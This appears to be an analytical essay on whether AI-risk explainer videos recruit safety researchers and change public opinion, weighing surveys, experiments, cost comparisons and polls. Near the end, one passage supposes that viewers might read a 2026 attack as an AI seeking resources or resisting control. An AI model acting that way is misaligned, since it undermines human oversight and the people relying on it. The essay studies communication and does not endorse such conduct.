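In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had made them interested in working on global catastrophic risks. The charity 80,000 Hours says it was one of the leading influences, and that 45 percent of the people it had significantly influenced said its podcast was an important part of that. It reported this in a post about expanding the podcast, so it had reason to choose a flattering result, but it is unlikely to have made up a figure from its own funder's survey.

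The result is stronger evidence for the effect of podcasts than of videos. 80,000 Hours adopted a video-first approach to its podcast only in late 2024, and YouTube made up 20 percent of the show's engagement time that year, so the people who answered in 2023 had mostly listened to long audio interviews. By June 2025 YouTube's share had reached 64 percent, but the charity suspected that this audience was less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

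A podcast may also reach people later, when they are already interested in AI risk. After the show turned mainly to AI, one forum reader told its makers that it had become a niche programme for people who already thought AI was very important, and that he couldn't imagine it getting anyone interested in AI work. He may have been too pessimistic, but somebody who has never thought about AI risk is more likely to click on a 34-minute documentary than on a three-hour interview. If the two formats reach people at different stages, the 45 percent is weak evidence about how well documentaries work.

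The 2024 EA Survey, which covers the effective altruism community, has the same limitation. Fifty-nine percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, more than for any other factor. Thirty-four percent listed it among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. These figures combine the charity's website, podcast, advice and other work. They also describe involvement in effective altruism, and most people who join that community do not become alignment researchers.

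Nearly all of this evidence is about work that predates ChatGPT. Miles had built his audience years earlier, AI Safety Support ran its survey almost two years before ChatGPT, and many of the people who answered Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey must have become interested before then. The EA Survey collected its responses before AI in Context existed. Abramovitch's poll was two months after the channel's first big video, so people who named Floyd had probably been interested in AI safety before they saw him.

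The closest thing to a test of recruitment by videos since ChatGPT is 80,000 Hours' review of its own advertising and YouTube sponsorships, which found that they attracted promising users at too high a cost. This is only weak evidence against mass video, because a sponsored minute in someone else's video is a poor proxy for a half-hour video about AI. The review also combined YouTube sponsorships with ordinary social media ads, which may have done worse.

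According to Messinger's retrospective, two people in the online chat of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, said they would choose the *AI 2027* video if a friend were to read or watch only one thing about AI risk. Their comments show that some insiders trust the video as an introduction, but not what their friends did afterwards.

### Whether mass-audience videos suit researchers

Technical AI safety needs people who can do machine learning, and videos made for a general audience may not persuade them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers about AI safety, and only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. A simple introduction could have told most of them something new at the time. Since then, ChatGPT and years of news coverage have probably introduced many researchers to the topic, so persuading them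 is now the harder task.

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics. He found it better to explain than to try to convince, to welcome questions, and to start from papers that other academics already respected. A documentary can include explanations and cite papers, but a sceptical researcher can't ask it questions. The first AI in Context video also has the drawback Matt Reardon identified, because it tells a story when a researcher would want to see the premises. A specialist who spots one doubtful assumption early may dismiss the rest.

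Miles's videos come closer to Hobbhahn's advice. They spend more time on mechanisms, and Computerphile presents him as another computer scientist explaining his subject. But good researchers can enjoy a story too, and some may well look up the forecast behind it. In Field's experiment, warnings about AI produced no significant change in experts' opinions, but the participants read short texts, so the result does not settle whether videos can change researchers' minds.

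Career stage may matter more than the format of the message in drawing researchers into AI safety. In the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers with five years of experience or less saw greater risk from human-level AI than more experienced researchers did, and Hobbhahn likewise found junior academics more sympathetic. A student choosing a thesis topic also gives up much less by switching than a professor who runs a laboratory. If the videos do bring in researchers, most are probably students who would have gone into technical work anyway.

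80,000 Hours was not aiming its videos specifically at technical researchers. In a September 2025 comment on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Messinger wrote that her team wanted to find out whether it could make good videos before concentrating on reaching the right audience. That was a sensible order for a new channel. Even if the first two videos recruited few researchers, that would not prove that documentaries cannot recruit them.

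### How many careers a $160,000 video has to change

Nobody knows how many careers the *AI 2027* video changed, but we can work out how many it would need to change to match another use of the money. A research training programme is a good comparison because it has the same purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* describes a grant of CHF 354,860 (about $395,608) to support students researching global catastrophic risks over a summer, and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research* dates the award to March 2024.

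The video cost about $160,000, or 40 percent of the grant, so it would be as cost-effective as the fellowship if it caused four career changes for every ten the fellowship caused. The two funders do not state how many students the grant supported, so the table uses three assumed numbers to calculate the cost per person. The last column shows the results if staff spent twice as long on the video as Messinger's figures suggest, which would raise its cost to about $270,000.

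| Assumed number of students | Cost per student | Career changes needed at $160,000 | Career changes needed at $270,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $39,561 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | $19,780 | 8 | 14 |
| 30 | $13,187 | 12 | 20 |

Counting every student as a career change, as these figures do, overstates the fellowship's effect, because some students would have entered the field without it and others will leave. If only half of 20 students count, each career change cost about $39,600, and the video needs to produce four career changes instead of eight. If the fellowship received any other money, the video would need even fewer.

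80,000 Hours' own spending gives a second benchmark. The charity spent $10.38 million in 2024 and knows of 142 people who found a position that year through its job board. If those placements were all it achieved, each cost about $73,000, and the video would need to lead to only two placements to be as cost-effective. The charity thinks the true number may be up to three times as high. At that upper limit, each placement cost about $24,000, and the video would need to lead to six or seven. But the board lists jobs in many fields, and some of those people would have found similar work anyway.

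Eight career changes from 10 million views is only one per 1.25 million, but it looks harder to achieve given how few viewers take even a small step. Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* brought 80,000 Hours 85 newsletter subscribers from 4.2 million views. At that rate, 10 million views would bring about 200 subscribers, and one in 25 of them would have to change career because of the video to reach eight. The rate for AI in Context should be higher, since its whole film is about AI risk and ends by sending viewers to 80,000 Hours. Some people will also change career without subscribing to anything.

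By the same measure, Miles's channel looks like a good investment. If it cost $1 million including his time, it would need about 51 career changes at $19,780 each to justify that, or 14 at $73,000. If only the roughly $300,000 he thinks he received in grants is counted, the numbers fall to 15 and 4. Over three days, Abramovitch came across three people who credited Miles, mostly at two places in one city, without looking for them. The whole field could easily contain 14 such people, and possibly 51.

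However, a viewer who decides to become an alignment researcher after watching the video still needs training, and somebody has to pay for it. If the video produces exactly eight recruits and each takes a fellowship place at $19,780, each new researcher costs about $40,000 including the video, twice as much as one who found the fellowship without help.

The extra money is worth spending if programmes lack good applicants. If they already turn good people away, a recruit from YouTube may take a place that would have gone to someone equally capable. In that case the gain is close to zero, even if the recruit credits the video.

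Figures from 80,000 Hours suggest that applicants are plentiful but the right ones are scarce. Its advisers received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. Its survey of employers about its job board found that the number of weaker candidates had grown since 2024. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, says that about half the people hired for positions the charity's headhunters work on were never in its database of 16,000 candidates. A video that sends thousands more average applicants would create more sorting work without filling those positions, but one that reaches a few strong engineers who had never heard of the charity could be worth far more than its cost.

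### Why the effect is hard to observe

If, as Abramovitch estimates, a career change takes one to three years, viewers who saw the first AI in Context video when it came out in July 2025 would change careers between July 2026 and July 2028. Only the quickest would have done so by October 2026, so a low count today would prove little. However, a funder who expects very powerful AI within a few years has good reason to care about how soon viewers change careers, as well as how many do.

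*How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on conversations with eleven researchers and warns that they were not a random sample and that survivorship bias may affect the results. The same warning applies to the people who thank Miles. For each of them, there may be others who watched the same videos, spent a year studying machine learning, and failed to find a job. Surveys of current researchers will miss these people, and the time they spent is also a downside of recruitment.

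Most people also have several influences, which makes credit hard to divide. In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi (2025) describes how he came to understand *AI 2027*. He first heard its authors on Patel's podcast, then read the full text while listening to the audio version, and later watched Spartz's video and, a month before writing, the one from 80,000 Hours. He learned more by cutting clips from interviews with Kokotajlo. If someone like him changed career, each of these creators could truthfully claim to have been an important influence, and a funder who added up their claims would count the same person several times.

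Trazzi concludes that funders should treat different kinds of video as successive steps and compare only videos that do the same job. Short clips, for example, introduce the subject, while technical podcasts inform people already working on it. His proposal avoids unfair comparisons, but funders still need to know where people drop out to decide how to divide money between the steps.

A better survey would ask newcomers separately where they first heard of AI risk, what convinced them, and what they would probably be doing otherwise. It would let people name a video before showing them a list, and ask for the year. At least one survey has asked something close to the second question. In the comments on the field-building analysis, the organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, mentioned a survey in which 70 people described which arguments about AI risk had won them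 over, and offered to share the results privately.

80,000 Hours may be in the best position to collect such data because it runs a video channel, an advising service and a job board. In December 2025, its video team still had no end measure. In the comments on her retrospective, Messinger said she hoped to have more clarity within a quarter or two, meaning by the end of June 2026.

The charity's later updates contain no such measure. In its half-year update, published in early 2026, it counts 181 new placements from the job board, based on a survey of 91 organisations, but for the MechaHitler video it reports the view count and Hank Green's recommendation. In March, Messinger and Floyd again gave view counts for the first two videos and conceded that the team could have made the next steps clearer. That summer, De Santis advertised a job that included evaluating the impact of episodes, but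 it was on the podcast team.

A job board is easier to evaluate than a video because people use it just before they apply, and employers usually know where an applicant saw the vacancy. People watch a video much earlier, and by the time a viewer is hired, nobody else may remember it. 80,000 Hours could use the landing page that the team built for its third video to follow viewers' careers. It could ask visitors what they do now, contact them again two years later, and compare those who changed career with similar people who found the charity another way.

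## Did the videos change public opinion?

A documentary that recruits ten good researchers may be a success even if everybody else forgets it. Changing public opinion takes far more people, and "opinion" covers at least four things:

- Awareness is whether people think of AI as a possible cause of catastrophe without a reminder.
- Concern is how likely or how worrying they find such a catastrophe.
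- Policy support is whether they favour measures such as regulation or a pause in development.
- Salience is how important they rank AI against other issues.

A video can change one of these without the others. For example, someone may finish a film convinced that AI could kill everyone and tell a pollster they want a pause, but still vote based on food prices.

### What randomised experiments found

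In a randomised experiment, people are assigned by chance to see a message or not, so the views of those who don't see it show what the others would probably have thought without it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments from 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines about AI as an existential risk, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

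The existential-risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The effect is small, but five headlines are little exposure compared with a half-hour documentary. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within days.

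They also tested the worry, raised by Meredith Whittaker and others, that talk of an AI apocalypse diverts attention from present problems. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance. In the third, the rating was 0.11 points higher, so people can apparently worry about both existential risk and present harms.

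Fear seems to work better than hope at making people take AI risk seriously. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about the risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mix of both, or no article. The frightening article raised the share who called the risk extremely high from 2 to 9 percent. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

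All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were not significant. If the pattern is real, a campaign for regulation should show viewers a remedy as well as a danger. Johanna urges caution because the dissertation is unpublished and tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the results.

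Short arguments had much less effect in an informal survey that Katja Grace describes in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). She and Nathan Young asked about 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then showed each person one argument and asked again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate, about 24 percent, rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

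One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than all but two of the real ones, so viewers who call a video convincing may not have changed their minds. The argument from expert opinion, on which the SciShow episode largely relied, did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested this was because the argument put the experts' estimate at around 5 percent, lower than many participants' starting point.

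In an earlier round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, but viewers of a real video are also likely to see counterarguments, at least in the comments.

All these experiments used text. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared video with text in two large randomised experiments on political messages. Video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, but was only slightly more persuasive than text. If this also holds for AI, the text experiments are a fair guide to how much a plain explainer video can persuade people. They are a poorer guide to the effect of a long film with a story and a presenter whom viewers have followed for years.

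### Studies without a control group

In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis describes a test in which 500 American and Dutch people each saw a news article or a video about AI risk and answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

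A second round followed in April 2023, with 350 Americans. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the article or video. Those from outlets that participants trusted, such as The Economist and CNN, generally had a larger effect than those from Fox News. This gives some support to ControlAI's approach of paying presenters whose viewers already trust them.

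Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the message. People often answer differently when they hear a question twice in one sitting, as 35 percent did in Grace and Young's survey, and somebody who has just watched a film about AI is bound to think of AI when the question is repeated. The Observatory's measure of awareness makes this problem worse, because it counts people who moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction but does not subtract those who moved it down. On average, 40 percent of the first 500 participants counted as more aware. By the same method, Grace and Young could have claimed to persuade 20 percent of their participants, leaving out the 15 percent who moved the other way.

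The Observatory did not measure how long the effect lasted. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. At that rate, the rise in the extinction estimate would shrink from 6.8 points to about 3.

Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand, so the result depends entirely on their own account of the change. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, especially if they know him.

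Wilson's figure of 0.228 (Cohen's f) measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on concern, and chance could easily explain those differences. It doesn't measure how much the texts changed people's concern, so it doesn't support his description of the effect as moderate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did survey people beforehand. In March 2026 Soares spoke briefly at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent.

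The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median jumps by a whole range whenever the middle answer changes. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

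This pattern is encouraging for videos that reach a general audience, because most of their viewers are newcomers. But people who go to an evening lecture with that title are unusual, and this audience started at about twice the average in Grace and Young's survey. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered the first survey but did not complete the second. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive it was.

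A proper test of a documentary would cost little compared with making one. A studio could show its film to 1,000 people chosen at random from a group of 2,000, show the rest an unrelated film, and survey everyone again three months later. Paying 2,000 people $10 an hour to watch 34 minutes would cost about $11,000, plus fees and the follow-up survey, while AI in Context's first video cost about $160,000 to make.

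### What the polls measured

Polls cover far more people than the experiments but do not show why people changed their minds. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) found 51 percent support for a temporary pause in some AI research. A YouGov poll that year found about 60 percent support for a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Differences in wording and method can therefore produce a gap as large as many of the changes that people attribute to events.

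*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) draws on a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. The most recent figures are Democratic pollster David Shor's autumn 2026 results, which thezvi reproduces.

| Date | What people answered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction | 6.9% | Existential Risk Observatory |
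| April 2023 | The same | 12.3% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| 2023 | Thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would lead to human extinction | 44% | Wilson |
| 2023 | Worried little or not at all about AI risks | 72% | Wilson |
| July 2023 | Agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% | Kestin and Soares |
| 2025 | Were concerned about losing control of AI | About 60% | Trippenbach and colleagues |
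| Autumn 2026 | Thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% | thezvi |
| Autumn 2026 | Rank of AI among issues important to voters | 22nd of 39 | thezvi |

Awareness grew by 78 percent in four months. (The Observatory reports growth of 178 percent, but that is the second round's figure as a percentage of the first's.) The comparison is imperfect because only the first round included Dutch participants. The Observatory attributes the rise to news coverage after ChatGPT's release, and at least 80 percent of the second group had heard of ChatGPT. Most of the big-budget explainers had not yet been made when the second round took place.

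Belief in the threat probably rose by less than the 20-point difference between the 2023 and 2026 results, because the questions differed. The earlier question was whether AI would lead to extinction, and the later one was whether it could pose a threat to survival, which is easier to agree with. Between those dates the trend was unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as steady, with some polls showing less concern about AI's harms and others showing growing optimism.

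The 2023 figures also show how far concern about AI can lag behind belief in the danger. In one poll, 44 percent thought extinction was at least somewhat likely, yet in another, 72 percent hardly worried about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31.2 percent of respondents disagreed with the Statement on AI Risk. Of these, 36 percent, or about 11 percent of everyone asked, said other priorities were more important. A person could give that answer and still accept an explainer's whole account of the danger.

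AI was still a low priority for the public in June 2025, when people in the Seismic survey ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In autumn 2026 it held a middling position in Shor's list, roughly level with crime, even though most voters think it could threaten humanity's survival.

### Is extinction the wrong message?

The Seismic Foundation thinks the message is part of the problem. In October 2025 it showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which in each set would be most and least likely to move them to act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Existential risk did worst overall, while jobs did best, followed by children.

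Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any of them changed an opinion, so it cannot show that. A message can rank last in such a test and still persuade people, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message pulled down the average for mental health.

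Jobs may not be as good a theme as the ranking implies either. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Seismic also says that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, but in the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI, similar to the shares who worried about relationships (60 percent) and jobs (57 percent). Extinction seems to differ from the other worries in how few people feel moved to act on it.

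Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves from anxiety. Johanna's results count against this, since the frightening article increased people's estimate of the risk the most. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them. The third, and most convincing, is that people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy, and argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

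The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 gave campaigners a real event of their own, though a far less terrible one. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the attack, and only then discussing possible catastrophes and the laws that might prevent them. Engagious says this order works with men and women on both the left and the right, but that is a judgement about how people react to messages, not a measured change in opinion.

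### How much could the videos explain?

By Shor's measure, AI's salience rose as much in one week in autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. The blogger thezvi says attention had been accelerating since the Hugging Face attack and reached a tipping point in September, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

The videos probably caused well below half of the total increase. Half of it came in that one week, and a resignation that made headlines is a much more likely cause of that jump than a video. The other half came over the previous year, when the Hugging Face attack and plenty of news about jobs could also have contributed.

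Search data from 2025 suggest something similar. AI in Context released its first documentary in July, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Searches are an imperfect measure, because someone who has just watched a half-hour video about AI risk has less need to look it up.

Audience size also limits how much the videos could have changed public opinion. AI in Context's first two documentaries and Species' most-viewed video have about 23 million views combined, and Rational Animations' full-length videos on all subjects have about 25 million. Suppose AI risk explainers have had 100 million views in total, 40 percent of them from Americans, and each viewer accounts for two views. The videos would then have reached 20 million Americans, or about 8 percent of the roughly 240 million who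 are eligible to vote.

| Viewers who change their answer to a poll question | Effect on the national result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 8.3 points |

The first and third rows roughly match the net share of people who raised their estimates in Grace and Young's survey and at the Harvard talk. Those rates are probably too high for a yes-or-no poll question, since someone can raise an estimate from 10 to 15 percent without changing their answer. Three times as many viewers would triple the effects, but even that would not fully explain a rise of 20 points. The table also counts viewers who are too young to vote, and most views end long before the video does.

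The calculation leaves out people who never watched a video but heard its argument from somebody who did. A few influential viewers could matter more than millions of others. According to thezvi, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Greg Casar, a member of Congress. thezvi also reports that a meeting Soares had planned with one representative after Coxon's resignation drew at least six. A video could likewise convince a journalist or a legislator's assistant, and no poll would detect it.

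Videos may also have affected how people interpreted later news. Someone who had already heard why an AI might seek resources or resist control could have seen the Hugging Face attack as an example of that behavior, while others saw an ordinary hack. But frightening news also makes people click on videos about AI. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to pay a randomly chosen group to watch a video, then survey the same people, along with a group who weren't paid to watch, before and after a later event.

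### Did "doomers" cause the distrust of AI?

Former White House adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment, crediting campaigners with much more influence than these figures support. He has a stake in the question, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he recently launched his own AI super PAC. The newspaper includes his accusation but no evidence from him.

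Some evidence supports him. Donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, and experiments show that warnings about extinction raise people's estimates of the risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, such warnings also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, so fear of extinction might make people more distrustful of AI in general. In the third experiment, the effect was smaller and not significant after correction.

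Sacks could also point out that the campaign began before the sponsored videos. AI safety nonprofits published the open letter calling for a pause and the Statement on AI Risk in spring 2023, and both drew wide coverage. That coverage may partly explain why 70 percent of voters agreed with the statement that July. Their agreement doesn't show that the coverage changed their minds, because people often agree with a sentence about preventing extinction the first time they hear it.

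The main problem with his theory is that most of the public's worries are not the ones AI safety groups have spent their money on. In October 2025 Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them most, followed by job loss. People can learn about deepfakes and scammers who clone a relative's voice without a campaign.

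Pessimism is also common outside the United States. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market, along with limited knowledge of the subject. Videos made mostly in English are unlikely to explain the pessimism in Germany and Italy, though Kurzgesagt and others reach viewers in other languages.

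Trippenbach and colleagues explain the distrust as part of a wider grievance, in which people who feel that the system works against them see AI as another part of that system. In the Seismic survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI's negative effects, and 42 percent of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Seismic's explanation fits other researchers' results better than Sacks's does, though he would presumably count Seismic among the "doomers".

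The accusation may become more accurate over time. Neither Travis M. nor Boffa and colleagues found that AI had become a strongly partisan issue, and AI safety groups are now turning to worries that people on both sides share. The Future of Life Institute funds videos about companies replacing workers, and Seismic recommends messages about jobs and children. If such campaigns succeed, they will strengthen fears that people already had, which will make it even harder to tell how much of the distrust the funders caused.
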